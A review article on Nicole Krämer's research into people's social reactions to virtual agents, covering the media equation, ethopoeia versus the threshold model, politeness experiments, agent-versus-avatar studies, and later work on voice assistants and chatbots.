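# Nicole Krämer's research on social reactions to virtual agents

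## The question, the competing explanations and Krämer's book

Nicole Krämer is a social psychologist at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. She studies how people behave towards virtual agents, which are animated on-screen characters whose speech and movement a computer program generates. People generally know that they are interacting with a program, but some still thank it, say goodbye to it, or pick the television programme most likely to make a good impression on it. Since about 1999, Krämer has investigated how far this behaviour goes and what causes it.

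She calls such behaviour a social reaction. In *Social Communicative Effects of a Virtual Program Guide*, Krämer (2005) called an effect of an agent social if the user's feelings, thoughts or actions resemble those that people show when they deal with other human beings. The definition requires only this resemblance, so somebody who says "thank you" to a video recorder has shown a social reaction even if she did it out of habit and would reject the idea that the recorder has feelings. Most of the theoretical dispute is about what goes on in her mind.

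A virtual agent can look exactly like an avatar, but the two differ in who controls them. Von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) build their research on this difference in *It doesn't matter what you are!*. An avatar carries out a particular person's actions, usually in real time, as a player's figure does in the game World of Warcraft. An agent's behaviour comes from an algorithm, as with their example Max, a talking character whose sentences and gestures a program generates without human help. Experimenters can therefore show everyone the same figure and vary only who participants believe is controlling it. In these experiments, "agency" means that belief. It is high if the participant thinks that a human controls the character and low if she thinks that a program does.

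### The media equation

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University found that people react socially even to ordinary desktop computers, without an animated face. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they drew on thirty-five studies to argue that people respond to computers, television and other media as they respond to real people and places. They accepted that people can overcome this response by thinking, but held that this takes effort and that nobody keeps it up for long.

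They took a published finding about how people treat each other, for instance that people like those who flatter them, and replaced one of the people with a computer. They then made the same substitution in the original experiment and ran it again with the same measures and statistical standards. If the result was the same, the rule held for computers as well. Researchers call this procedure "computers as social actors", or CASA.

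Reeves and Nass based their model case on a rule of politeness. A person who asks for an opinion of himself gets a kinder answer than a third party who asks about him. The answers he gets should also vary less, because politeness leads people with different opinions to give similar replies.

Twenty-two people took part in the laboratory, one at a time, using a NeXT computer that displayed only text and buttons. It showed them twenty facts about Americans, such as a poll figure on how many teenagers kiss on a first date. After each fact, the participants indicated how much they already knew about it. They believed that their answers would determine what they saw next, but everyone got the same facts in the same order. They then took a test and received marks, after which the screen displayed a message praising the computer's own performance. Half of the participants then rated the computer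 on that same machine, using twenty-two adjectives that included "competent", "fair" and "friendly". The other half answered the same questions about the first computer on a second one across the room.

Participants who stayed at the first machine rated it more favorably on twenty of the twenty-two adjectives, and their ratings varied less. When the experimenters explained what they had expected, every participant denied having been polite to a computer and was sure they would never do so.

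Eleven people per group is a small sample for such a broad claim, but Reeves and Nass repeated the experiment, first with a paper questionnaire in place of the second computer and then with spoken instead of written text, and found the difference each time. Inexperience cannot explain the difference either, since they had chosen people who used computers every day, many of whom wrote programs. Other researchers in the same tradition extended the list of rules. According to the survey by von der Pütten and colleagues, people judged a computer with a female voice more competent on love and relationships, and one with a male voice more competent on technology. They liked a computer that paid them compliments even when they knew the compliments were random, and they disclosed more about themselves after the computer had displayed some information about itself.

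The politeness experiment compares one computer with another and includes no human interviewer. It can therefore show that people follow the same rule with machines as with each other, but not that they follow it as strongly. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon acknowledged in 2000 that a direct comparison was missing. Experiments that compare agents with avatars are one way to provide it, and the two main explanations predict different results for them.

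### Ethopoeia and the threshold model

Nass and his colleagues called their explanation ethopoeia. On this account, a social cue is enough to trigger a social script, a sequence of behaviour that the person has learned from dealing with people and now carries out automatically. A social cue is a feature that people usually find only in other humans, such as natural speech, turn-taking in conversation, or a role like that of a tutor. Nass called this response "mindless", a word he borrowed from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it for a failure to draw new distinctions. The user does not consider whether the rule for human tutors also applies to a computer tutor. Ethopoeia therefore differs from anthropomorphism, the mistaken belief that a machine is human, which Nass's participants consistently denied holding.

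Reeves and Nass gave the theory an evolutionary basis. For nearly all of our species' history, anything that acted socially was a person, so a brain that responded immediately and automatically was an advantage. Modern media, they wrote, "engage old brains". But evolution could explain, at most, why people readily treat a speaking thing as a person. The particular manners come from upbringing. Parents and teachers drill politeness into children, as Reeves and Nass themselves point out, and stereotypes about who understands technology can hardly be older than technology.

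In its original form, the theory is all or nothing. If some social cue is present, people follow the social script. Nass and Moon later suggested that computers with more human characteristics are more likely to prompt social behaviour. Von der Pütten and colleagues turned this into a separate hypothesis, which they named the revised ethopoeia concept. It holds that people react socially to every system with social cues, and that they react more often or more strongly when there are more cues. An early result from Reeves and Nass points the other way. When they replaced text with a human voice, surely an additional cue, people were no more polite than they had been to text.

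Jim Blascovich, a social psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, assumed the opposite, that people respond socially to people. In his threshold model, social influence depends on "social verification", the degree to which someone experiences an exchange as meaningful communication with another in a shared reality. Agency and behavioural realism, meaning how closely the character's behaviour resembles a human's, both contribute to social verification, and more of one can make up for less of the other. If the user thinks that a human controls the figure, it can influence her even if it moves stiffly, but if she thinks that a program controls it, its behaviour must be very realistic to reach the threshold. Von der Pütten and colleagues take this to mean that an agent must behave so realistically that the user cannot distinguish it from an avatar.

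The three positions give different forecasts for the same character.

| | Believed to be a program, little human-like behaviour | Believed to be a program, much human-like behaviour | Believed to be controlled by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethopoeia | Social reactions, if there is any social cue | Social reactions | The same as for a program with the same cues |
| Revised ethopoeia | Weaker social reactions | Stronger social reactions | The same as for a program with the same cues |
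| Threshold model | No social reactions | Social reactions only if realism is very high | Social reactions even if realism is low |

An experiment that varies only the character's behaviour therefore cannot settle much, because the revised ethopoeia concept and the threshold model both allow a lively agent to evoke stronger social reactions than a wooden one. They disagree about whether people react differently to a wooden figure when they believe a human is controlling it. Blascovich's threshold model implies a large difference, which shrinks as the figure becomes more realistic. Both versions of Nass's ethopoeia theory imply no difference. An experimenter has to vary both belief and behaviour to see which theory is right.

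The politeness experiment fits the threshold model badly. Participants were polite to plain text on a monitor, although it had almost no behavioural realism and none of them took it for a person. A defender of Blascovich could reply that he was describing encounters with virtual others in a virtual environment, and that kind ratings on a questionnaire are a weak form of social influence. That reply has some force, but it means the model explains less.

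Von der Pütten and colleagues mention three further explanations, which they set aside before running their own experiment:

- **Novelty.** People might react socially only because the situation is new to them, and stop once they are used to it. The group did not test this because most systems of the time were not robust enough to spend even three weeks in an ordinary household, which is a practical obstacle and no refutation.
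- **Deficits in the user.** Social reactions might come from ignorance, youth or psychological problems. The group called this idea obsolete, since many studies had found the reactions in healthy adults.
- **The programmer.** People might really be addressing the human who wrote the program. The group regarded an earlier study by Nass and S. Shyam Sundar as having dealt with this.

Reeves and Nass had two arguments of their own against the programmer explanation. The weaker one is that no participant reported thinking of a programmer. Reeves and Nass also hold that people cannot observe their own social reactions to machines, and they disregard the same participants' denials of politeness, so they cannot rely heavily on what those participants failed to notice. The stronger argument is that participants who had used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both. If their politeness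 had been meant for the programmer, moving to the second machine should have made no difference, but it did.

Novelty is the explanation Krämer herself has treated as open. In the 2005 paper, she pointed out that participants in laboratory studies encounter a new technology for about half an hour. She compared them with early television viewers, some of whom did their hair on a Saturday evening because the newscaster was coming into their home. They stopped once they got used to the fact that he could not see them.

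### From nonverbal communication to virtual helpers

Krämer came to virtual agents through research on nonverbal behaviour. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* from Universität Duisburg-Essen, she worked in the department of the psychologist Gary Bente at the University of Cologne from 1998 to 2007. Her 2001 dissertation used computer animation to study the social and emotional effects of nonverbal behaviour. With animation, an experimenter can change one movement of a figure and keep everything else the same, which no human actor can do. An experimenter who works this way is already measuring how people respond to an artificial character, so studying that response in its own right is a small step.

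That step came about through EMBASSI, a project funded by the German research ministry to develop ways of operating home electronics and public service systems. From 1999 to 2003, Krämer and Bente helped develop and evaluate its human-like interface agents. One prototype, a television and video recorder with an animated face, was the setting for Krämer's 2005 experiment on how people talk to such a device. In *Interactions with Artificial Entities Reloaded* (2021), Krämer and Bente looked back on their original plan. They had proposed to vary an agent's appearance and behaviour, to measure whether people accept it, how efficiently they work with it and how it changes what they do, and to check whether the results depend on the task and the individual user. Engineers would have tested efficiency anyway. The psychologists added the social-psychological side of evaluating interface agents, the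 subject of Krämer's 2001 article *Mehr als Usability* ("More than usability").

She also went to work with the people whose theories and systems she was testing. In September 2005 she was a guest of Blascovich in Santa Barbara. In September 2008 she visited Jonathan Gratch at the University of Southern California, whose group had built the Rapport Agent, a character that responds to a human speaker with suitable listening behaviour. Von der Pütten, Krämer, Gratch and Sin-Hwa Kang then used that agent to test Blascovich's model against Nass's. With the computer scientist Stefan Kopp she studied Max, first as a museum guide and later in experiments on politeness and smiling. She and Kopp have continued to collaborate. In *Revisiting Human-Agent Communication* (2021), they discussed the roles of jointly constructing a conversation and understanding mental states in communication between humans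 and agents. Krämer has held the Duisburg-Essen chair in social psychology, media and communication since 2007. More recently she led a four-year project on voice assistants in families, which, according to Universität Bielefeld's *When Alexa joins the family* (2023), investigated how the assistants affect people's communication and relationships.

In 2006 Krämer completed her habilitation, the qualification for a professorship in Germany, with a thesis called *Soziale Wirkungen virtueller Helfer* ("Social effects of virtual helpers"), which she published as a book under the same title in 2008. "Virtueller Helfer" is her German term for a virtual agent, which she had used in print since at least 2003.

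In the same year, Krämer reviewed some of the evidence on the book's subject in English. Her two-page review, *Social Effects of Virtual Assistants* (Krämer, 2008), appeared in a conference volume edited by Prendinger, Lester and Ishizuka (2008). It begins with the claim, from the title of a 1988 paper, that talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend. Krämer argues that social cues have since made the difference smaller. Users of the television system spoke to it more when it had a face, and elderly people told longer stories to an artificial child than they did with no listener. The story result is weak evidence for an effect specific to agents, because many other kinds of listener would probably also draw longer stories than no listener.

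Other evidence concerns what people say to agents. At the Heinz Nixdorf museum in Paderborn, 57 per cent of the visitors who used Max greeted it. Krämer discounts this somewhat, because Max had probably greeted them first. She finds it more surprising that at least 30 per cent said goodbye, since they could have just stepped back from the keyboard. More than a third of the questions to Max either implied that it was like a human or tested whether it was. Visitors asked, for example, whether it had a girlfriend and whether it could dance. A visitor who asks a cartoon figure about its girlfriend may be making conversation or testing the program's limits, but saying goodbye is harder to explain as a test.

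Krämer concludes that giving a system a human-like body is related to getting human-like communication from its users. This conclusion rests on comparing interfaces with and without a face, and more than one cause could explain it. To suggest how a face has its effect, she draws on the communication theorist Paul Watzlawick, who held that one cannot not communicate. People wait patiently while a text display shows nothing, but when a face on the screen shows nothing, they take the blankness for a reply, conclude that the system has not understood them, and repeat the sentence.

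## Politeness and other changes in how people speak to an agent

Krämer's observation about blank faces comes from the television experiment she published in 2005, which used the EMBASSI prototype at a Sony site in Stuttgart. Sixty-five people, aged 12 to 72, carried out three tasks. In the first and third they chose a programme from the listings and arranged to record it, and in the second they had to record a particular talk show. They could select on-screen buttons with the remote control or speak, for instance by saying "James Bond", and they could switch at any time. Krämer varied how the system replied. One version replied only in text, another also spoke, and the third spoke through an animated face with matching lip movements.

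People spoke most to the face, making an average of 4.73 speech inputs per interaction (one person doing one task), compared with 3.33 with speech and 1.98 with text. To analyse what people said, Krämer counted utterances instead. There were 943, or about 6.1 per interaction with the face, 4.5 with speech and 3.1 with text.

| | Text | Speech | Talking face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 55 | 49 | 91 |
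| Speech inputs per interaction | 1.98 | 3.33 | 4.73 |
| Utterances | 168 | 220 | 555 |
| "Thanks" or "thank you" | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| "Please" | 37 | 54 | 159 |
| "You" | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Interactions with a personalised request | 1 of 34 | 1 of 42 | 12 of 79 |

A personalised request addresses the system directly, as in "show me" or "could you show", while an impersonal one only names a channel. Two coders classified the requests without knowing which interface each person had used. Their figures cover 155 of the 195 interactions, presumably those in which people spoke.

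Some participants went beyond requests and greeted the face, called it "little one" or comforted it when it reported an error. After several failures, one of them said, "You do not like me, do you?" Yet participants rated the face no higher than the text or speech interface, and they didn't finish their tasks faster or in fewer steps with it. They still tended to pick the face when they could choose any interface.

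### How much the face explains

Participants' free choice of interface makes this result harder to interpret, because people who enjoy talking to machines may have picked the face for that reason. Three groups had a fixed interface for two tasks and chose their own for the last, while a fourth group chose every time. If the groups were about equal in size, participants chose the interface in roughly half of all interactions and in nearly two-thirds of those with the face. The overall analysis also treats the 195 interactions as if they came from 195 people, so one talkative participant counts three times.

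Both problems are largely absent from the second task. Each person contributed one interaction, everyone had to record the same programme, and only the fourth group had chosen its interface. People again made significantly more speech inputs with the face than with text (p = .014), which is the best evidence in the experiment. But the face also came with a voice, which the text interface lacked. Krämer found no significant difference between text and speech, and she reports no test of the face against speech alone. Her advice that designers display a human-like face if they want users to talk is therefore slightly stronger than her statistics support.

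The evidence on politeness is weaker. Krämer did not test the word counts for significance, and the seven thanks could have come from one or two people. Even if participants had thanked the text and the face at the same rate per utterance, there would have been about a one in six chance of all seven thanks going to the face. "Please" was more common, so its counts are more informative. Krämer writes that the text interface induced almost no social behaviour of this kind, but people said "please" to it 22 times per hundred utterances, against 29 for the face. Most of the increase in the total count of "please" came from people talking more to the face. The coders also recorded greetings and polite phrasing such as "could you kindly", and neither differed significantly between the interfaces.

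Personalised requests did differ (p = .024), and so did two other categories in the coding scheme, exact repetitions of a command and slightly altered ones. Each type of repetition occurred in more than half of the interactions with the face and in 29 to 38 per cent of the others. The scheme had 27 categories, and with that many tests one or two would be likely to cross the usual threshold by chance.

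Participants had an obvious technical reason to repeat themselves. The prototype sometimes failed to recognise speech, and the experimenters had encouraged them to try again when that happened. Krämer noticed that participants worded their wishes more freely when they saw the face, although they had practised the commands beforehand. Freer wording is harder for a speech recogniser, so the face may have led to more failures, more repetitions and a higher count of speech inputs. Krämer's explanation is that participants took the unmoving face as a sign that they should say more. The paper does not include a count of recognition failures for each interface, which would help to decide between these explanations. The face changes how people talk under either explanation, but if the technical one is right, the amount of talk is a poor measure of how social they felt.

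A faulty recogniser cannot so easily explain what people choose to watch. In *The ghost in the machine* (2003), Krämer, Gary Bente and J. Piesk studied users of a television and video system whose options included a documentary about Albert Einstein and a James Bond film. According to Krämer's summary, people tended to choose the documentary when a human-like face was present. She counts this as impression management, the effort to make others think well of oneself. This reaction is more interesting than saying "please" because a habit of speech cannot produce it. The result does not show whom the participants wanted to impress, though. The face may have reminded them that the researchers would also see their choice.

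### Max asks for an opinion

In a study published in 2005, Stefan Kopp, Krämer and their colleagues found that many visitors who typed to Max in the Paderborn museum greeted it and said goodbye, although no experimenter had told them what to do. This makes it less likely that people are polite to agents only because they are in a laboratory. But the study did not include a version of Max without a body for comparison, so it cannot show how much Max's appearance contributed.

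*Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) repeated Nass's politeness experiment with Max in place of the computer. Sixty-three people talked to Max for ten minutes and then evaluated it. Max questioned one group, a second group filled in a paper questionnaire facing Max, and a third filled it in in a different room. The people Max questioned gave better ratings than those who filled in the questionnaire in front of it.

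Politeness would produce this difference, but so might the change from talking to writing on paper. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, left the paper condition out of a repeat of Nass's experiment for this reason. The group in the other room matters here because it also wrote on paper. If people are polite only to whoever asks the question, the two paper groups should be equally frank. If Max's presence is enough to restrain people, those facing it should be kinder than those next door. If those next door were as kind as the people Max questioned, politeness would be a poor explanation. The study's abstract gives no result for the group next door, and the comparison it does give changes both the questioner and the medium.

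Hoffmann and colleagues also report that they ruled out the programmer explanation, and that gender and computer literacy affected how people evaluated Max.

### Repeating the politeness experiment

Max has a face, a voice and gestures, but Nass originally claimed that plain text is enough to make people polite to a computer. Attempts to repeat that result have had little success. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, twenty-five people each performed seven tasks with a handheld computer or a smartphone. When the device was present during the evaluation, they named fewer things they liked about it and more that they disliked, the opposite of what politeness would predict. The study is weak evidence because it had only twenty-five people spread over five devices.

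Heyselaar's study is harder to dismiss. It follows the version of the experiment that Nass and his colleagues published in 1994, which had ten students in each condition, and it uses their scripts. As in the original, the computer called itself "this computer" and never "I". Of 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, 74 rated the computer on the same machine and 58 on an identical one next door. In 1994 the average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. In the repeat it was 5.7 on both. The answers also varied about equally in the two groups, whereas in 1994 they had varied less on the same machine. With so many more participants, Heyselaar was very unlikely to miss an effect of the original size.

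Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. The Stanford students of the early 1990s used computers daily for e-mail and word processing, but they had never encountered one that commented on their answers. Krämer had left this novelty explanation open in 2005. The experiment does not test it directly, because much besides novelty changed in those thirty years. The handheld study also counts against it, because its participants had never used a handheld computer before and still were not polite to it.

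Heyselaar mentions another possibility, that participants now assume all computers are connected. Someone who believes that the first machine can read what she types on the second has reason to be polite on both. The averages fit this explanation rather well, since ratings given on the same machine barely changed between the two studies, while those given on the other machine rose from 4.5 to 5.7. A comparison of averages across three decades and two countries is loose, and the Dutch students may just have thought the tutor was decent. Still, the repeat would be more convincing if participants could have seen that the second machine had no connection to the first.

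If people are no longer polite to bare text, the earlier finding that they were is a much weaker objection to Blascovich's threshold model. The change would be a bigger problem for Nass's ethopoeia, at least for the version that explains social reactions by our old brains, because brains do not evolve in thirty years, whereas learned scripts can change in that time. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes a revised theory in which people apply scripts learned from dealing with media as well as from dealing with each other. This theory can accommodate both results, but it predicts less.

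### Chatbots

According to the same paper, the original thesis should hold for chatbots, since they are still new and give stronger social cues than desktop computers did. Recent studies have mostly measured how users phrase their messages, rather than collecting ratings as Nass did.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in about 250,000 conversations with AI systems. The tone was blunt in 81.5 per cent of them, meaning that users gave terse commands without softening. It was neutral in 11.6 per cent, polite in 5.6 per cent and rude in 0.9 per cent. The polite category included "please", "thank you" and expressions of appreciation. The figures don't cover messages to people, and many messages between colleagues are also terse.

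Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, make the missing comparison between human and AI partners in an experiment with 1,684 participants. According to the summary in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), politeness fell over the course of a session, and it fell faster with an AI than with another human. A human-like figure on the screen slowed the fall. This agrees with the direction of Krämer's 2005 results, and the sample is far larger than hers. The experiment also suggests that people start out with similar manners towards both partners but give them up sooner with a machine. Neither ethopoeia nor the threshold model covers this change over time.

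Voice also seems to increase politeness. The same summary describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which 25 people used more polite expressions when they spoke to ChatGPT than when they typed. Reeves and Nass had found no such increase when they added a voice to their computer. In their experiment, though, only the computer switched from text to speech. People who speak to ChatGPT also switch from typing to speaking themselves, and they may simply talk more politely than they type.

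### Voice assistants and lasting habits

In *Communication style adaptation in human-computer interaction* (2024), Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues, including Krämer, tested whether a machine's manners affect how people speak. In a preregistered laboratory experiment, 133 participants each talked to a voice assistant that was either polite or not, and whose phrasing was either machine-like or natural. The researchers analysed how participants spoke to the assistant and in another communication situation afterwards.

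The researchers wanted to separate two reasons why people might adapt how they speak to an assistant. People may adapt in order to be understood, a process called grounding, in which case they should stop when the exchange ends. Or the assistant's style may prime them, making certain words come to mind more easily, in which case the effect could carry over into their next conversation.

Participants adapted their language while they talked to the assistant. With the polite version, they said "bitte" ("please") more often and used more softening words, such as "vielleicht" ("perhaps"). With the machine-like version, they used fewer words and more functional phrasing. Neither change was detectable afterwards, which favours grounding as the explanation. People pick up a foreign shopkeeper's vocabulary because it works, and adapting to a voice assistant makes sense for the same reason, whether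 or not they regard it as a social partner. By Krämer's definition, this is still a social reaction, because people do the same with each other.

Horstmann and colleagues infer that the adaptation is unconscious, because the assistant's style did not affect how people evaluated it. The television experiment also found a difference in how people spoke but not in their ratings. However, the inference is not secure, because someone can deliberately copy a machine's curt style without thinking better or worse of the machine.

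Horstmann, Artelt and colleagues (2024) point out that a single laboratory session cannot rule out habits that build up over months. Their paper, *Konversation mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Conversation with artificial intelligence"), is the closing paper of IMPACT, the project on voice assistants that Krämer led. It draws on a survey that followed 128 families with a voice assistant for two and a half years. The families used it about six times a day. Parents said that they spoke politely to it, but less so as time went on. They described their children as less polite than themselves, with no change over the period. Insults were rare throughout.

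The decline among parents matches the novelty explanation's prediction, and it is better evidence than Heyselaar's because it was observed in the same people over time. Parents enjoyed the device more as time passed, so they had not lost interest in it, but they became less likely to see it as a social being, which few had done at the start. Parents who felt closer to their assistant were more polite to it, while children who felt closer to theirs insulted it more, according to their parents. The researchers compare these insults to teasing between friends.

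These findings rest on parents' reports about themselves and their children. The closing paper warns that such reports may understate social reactions, because people often treat machines socially without realising it and later deny it. Yet these parents, unlike Nass's participants, did not deny being polite. Ethopoeia was not meant to explain why parents knowingly say "please" to a loudspeaker, perhaps out of habit or for the benefit of a listening child.

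The project also included a five-week field study of families who had never owned a smart speaker. They became less satisfied with the device the more often they gave up on a request after a misunderstanding. Clearing up a misunderstanding did not make them more satisfied, probably because it took too much effort. The paper concludes that users do most of the work of being understood, because they have to adapt their speech to the device, and it recommends systems that also adapt to users.

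There is only limited evidence on whether any of this changes how people treat each other. Brigham Young University's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) reports that two of the university's researchers surveyed and observed 274 people and found no sign that digital assistants were making adults ruder to other humans. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* still calls the effect on real-life interactions unclear.

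## Whether it matters that people think a human is there

Nearly everyone in the politeness studies knew that their partner was a machine. Krämer's group used the Rapport Agent, the listening character from Gratch's laboratory, to find out whether that knowledge makes a difference. The agent responds to a speaker without understanding what she says. A microphone records the pitch and loudness of her voice, a stereo camera tracks her head, and software uses both signals to time the character's nods and posture shifts. Of the three components of rapport (mutual attention, positivity and coordination), the program concentrates on the last.

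For their 2010 experiment, von der Pütten and colleagues turned the listener into a simple interviewer with five recorded sentences, which an experimenter started by hand. The character said it was ready, asked about the participant's most special experience of the day before, the characteristics she was proudest of, and the biggest disappointment of her life, and then thanked her.

Eighty-three people from the Los Angeles area met the same female figure with the same voice. The experimenter told half of them that it was a software program, and the other half that it copied the head movements of another participant in another room, who had been told to ask three set questions and answer none. This story explained why a human partner would say so little. *Who's there?*, a conference paper by von der Pütten, Krämer and Gratch about the same 83 people, reports that the experimenter also left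 the room for a minute, supposedly to check that the other person was ready.

The researchers also varied the character's behaviour. For about half of each group, it gave quick double nods while the participant spoke and a slower nod when she finished an answer. For the rest, it breathed, blinked and shifted its posture but never nodded, so it seemed to stare.

Afterwards, the participants described their mood, the character's personality and their rapport with it. They also filled in two questionnaires on social presence, the sense of being with another social being. One, by the psychologist Jeremy Bailenson and his colleagues, has five items, including one on whether it feels as if another person is in the room. The other, the Networked Minds questionnaire, measures several parts of social presence, including mutual awareness, attention, empathy and mutual understanding. The researchers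 also counted the participants' words and hesitations and coded how much they revealed about themselves.

Whether people believed a human was there affected only one of about twenty measures. Those who thought they were talking to a program felt more scared and ashamed afterwards (p = .022). This is odd if a human audience has more influence, since people usually feel more embarrassed in front of a person than a machine.

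Nodding changed three measures. People said more to the nodding character, 226 words on average against 119 (p = .008), and felt more mutual awareness (p = .035). They also thought it weaker and more naive (p = .018), probably because it nodded at everything they said. Word counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 221 in the nodding group, so a few long stories may account for much of the difference in word counts.

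Von der Pütten and colleagues concluded that the threshold model had failed. The model predicts weaker social reactions to the program that never nodded than in the other three conditions, but they found no interaction between belief and behaviour. A defender of the model could object that a few nods do not make a character realistic. Von der Pütten and colleagues replied that neither version of the program would then have reached the threshold, so believing that a human was there should have made a large difference whether or not the character nodded.

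### Character or text chat

In the 2010 experiment, the character had a body, a voice and a turn in the conversation even when it didn't nod, so both versions gave many social cues and one gave slightly more. *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten, Krämer and Gratch, 2012) used a larger difference, replacing the character with text for half of the 90 participants. Everyone got the same questions and answered aloud. Again, half believed the questions came from another participant, and half believed they came from a computer.

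This time, believing a human was there raised social presence on Bailenson's scale from 3.24 to 4.18 out of 7 (p = .001) but changed nothing else. Compared with text, the character increased mutual awareness (p below .001) and self-reported attention (p = .010), and softened negative judgements of the partner. For this last effect, the table gives an F value of 4.516 and p = .036, but the paper's text gives 15.207, which is the F value for mutual awareness. The table is probably right, because its averages fit the smaller value.

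Appel and colleagues acknowledge that attention may have been higher with the character because people had to listen or miss what it said, while the written questions stayed on the screen. In the text condition, the groups also differed in more than what they believed. To make a human partner believable, the researchers added a delay of 15 to 30 seconds before each question and a notice that the other participant was typing. People who believed their partner was a computer saw a plain window.

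The character did not get people to talk more than the text did, so the earlier word counts may have a different explanation. Perhaps a motionless stare, which a text window doesn't have, puts people off more than nodding encourages them.

### What the numbers can support

Neither paper contains the following calculations, which use only the published averages, standard deviations and p values. At the usual 5 per cent level, one test in twenty gives a significant result when there is no real effect. With about 20 measures, each factor should therefore produce about one significant difference by chance, which is the number belief produced in 2010.

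The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which lowers the limit to about .0025.

| Experiment | What differed | Measure | Difference in standard deviations | p | Below .0025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Belief | Fear and shame | 0.51 | .022 | No |
| 2010 | Nodding | Words spoken | 0.61 | .008 | No |
| 2010 | Nodding | Character seen as weak and naive | 0.53 | .018 | No |
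| 2010 | Nodding | Mutual awareness | 0.47 | .035 | No |
| 2012 | Belief | Social presence | 0.68 | .001 | Yes |
| 2012 | Character or text | Mutual awareness | 0.83 | below .001 | Yes |
| 2012 | Character or text | Attention to partner | 0.56 | .010 | No |
| 2012 | Character or text | Negative judgement | 0.45 | .036 | No |

None of the 2010 effects remain significant after the correction, but two of the 2012 effects do, including one effect of belief. The correction is strict, especially for measures that overlap as much as these, so the other effects may still be real. But in both papers, the case for social cues rests largely on a count of three significant effects against one, which is too fragile to support it.

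The null results are just as uncertain. With about 40 people on each side, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and it would miss a difference of 0.3 about seven times in ten. The interaction that the threshold model predicts is even harder to detect, because it compares four groups of about 20. For the same 80 per cent chance, the gap between human and program would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations wider for the staring character than for the nodding one. Von der Pütten and colleagues note that ethopoeia amounts to the null hypothesis, which an experiment cannot verify. Their results rule out a very large effect of belief on most measures, but not a moderate one.

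Appel and colleagues explained the effect of belief on social presence by the wording of Bailenson's scale. The scale refers to a person who seems conscious and alive, so participants who had just been told that their partner was a person would naturally agree. They recommended changing the wording to "interaction partner". But the 2010 participants answered the same scale after similar instructions, and belief made no difference. If the wording alone were responsible, it should have had the same effect then. The discrepancy could be due to chance, since the earlier experiment would have missed an effect of this size about one time in eight. It could also be due to the typing notice in the chat window.

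The proposed rewording also has a problem. Researchers commonly define social presence as awareness of another sentient being. If people sense such a being more strongly when they believe a human is there, their belief has affected what the scale is meant to measure.

### Larger comparisons

Pooling many experiments makes smaller effects visible. Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015) did this for social influence in *Avatars Versus Agents* and found that avatars have more influence than agents. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, object that the 2015 analysis averaged feelings, judgements, task performance and bodily reactions together. Such an average cannot show which reactions depend on a human partner.

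Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss analysed social presence, evaluations of the character and behaviour separately in a meta-analysis of 20 virtual reality experiments with 911 people. Believing that a human was there raised social presence by 0.65 standard deviations, almost exactly the difference that Appel and colleagues had tried to explain away. It improved evaluations of the character by 0.30, an effect small enough that Krämer's experiments would usually have missed it. It had no detectable effect on behaviour.

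Felnhofer and colleagues conclude that belief affects deliberate responses but not automatic ones. This fits a more detailed version of the threshold model, in which the importance of belief depends on the kind of response. In an example from Appel and colleagues, a character that fires a loud gun frightens people whether a human or a computer controls it, but a character's praise after a joint task may matter more if a human controls the character. Under this version, Blascovich would expect belief to affect social presence, as it did. It is harder for him to explain why belief did not affect what people revealed about themselves, because answering an intimate question is a deliberate act.

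The distinction between deliberate and automatic responses is not clear-cut, though. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund in which people heard recorded speech from a computer. Those who believed a human was interviewing them smiled more and filled more silences, but they did not rate the interviewer differently. Belief affected behaviour but not evaluations, the reverse of the pattern in virtual reality.

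Zhou and colleagues combined 146 studies that compared human partners with chatbots, robots and virtual characters that performed equally well, and analysed 23 kinds of response separately. People shared and helped less when the partner was an agent (0.65 standard deviations), and they credited it with less capacity for intentional action (0.71). Social presence was lower by 0.28, but this result depended on how the researchers handled missing data. Self-disclosure and people's willingness to rely on their partner or adapt to it hardly differed.

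Many of those studies compared a robot with a human, so the partners differed in more than whether they were human. When the partners looked alike, as in Krämer's experiments, the gap in likeability shrank from 0.54 to a non-significant 0.06. People who only imagined an encounter expected an agent to be much worse than a human in qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs, but people who actually had an encounter reported no such difference. Some of the apparent preference for humans therefore comes from people's expectations rather than their experience.

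### Human and AI labels

Language models have made it easy to repeat the experiment with much richer conversation. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which more than 6,000 people rated empathic messages written by an AI. Participants found the messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Those who merely suspected that a human had used AI help also felt less empathy and support. Rubin and colleagues report that the effect came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care.

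*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 492 people. Participants used a typed version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which strangers become closer by answering increasingly personal questions. In emotionally engaging exchanges, they felt closer to the AI than to a human partner, but only if they believed the AI was human.

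Both results fit poorly with ethopoeia, which predicts the same reaction to the same words. The second also fits poorly with the threshold model, in which realistic behaviour can make up for the lack of a human. An AI that can outdo people at creating closeness is surely realistic enough, yet it lost its advantage when participants knew it was an AI.

The label does not always matter. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants read relationship advice from humans and from an AI, with true, false or neutral labels. They preferred the AI's advice on overall quality and on two of three aspects of empathy, whatever the label, although the researchers had predicted that an AI label would lower the ratings. Good advice is useful whoever wrote it, but "I feel for you" is worth less if nobody feels anything. That would explain why Rubin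 and colleagues found the label most important for expressions of care.

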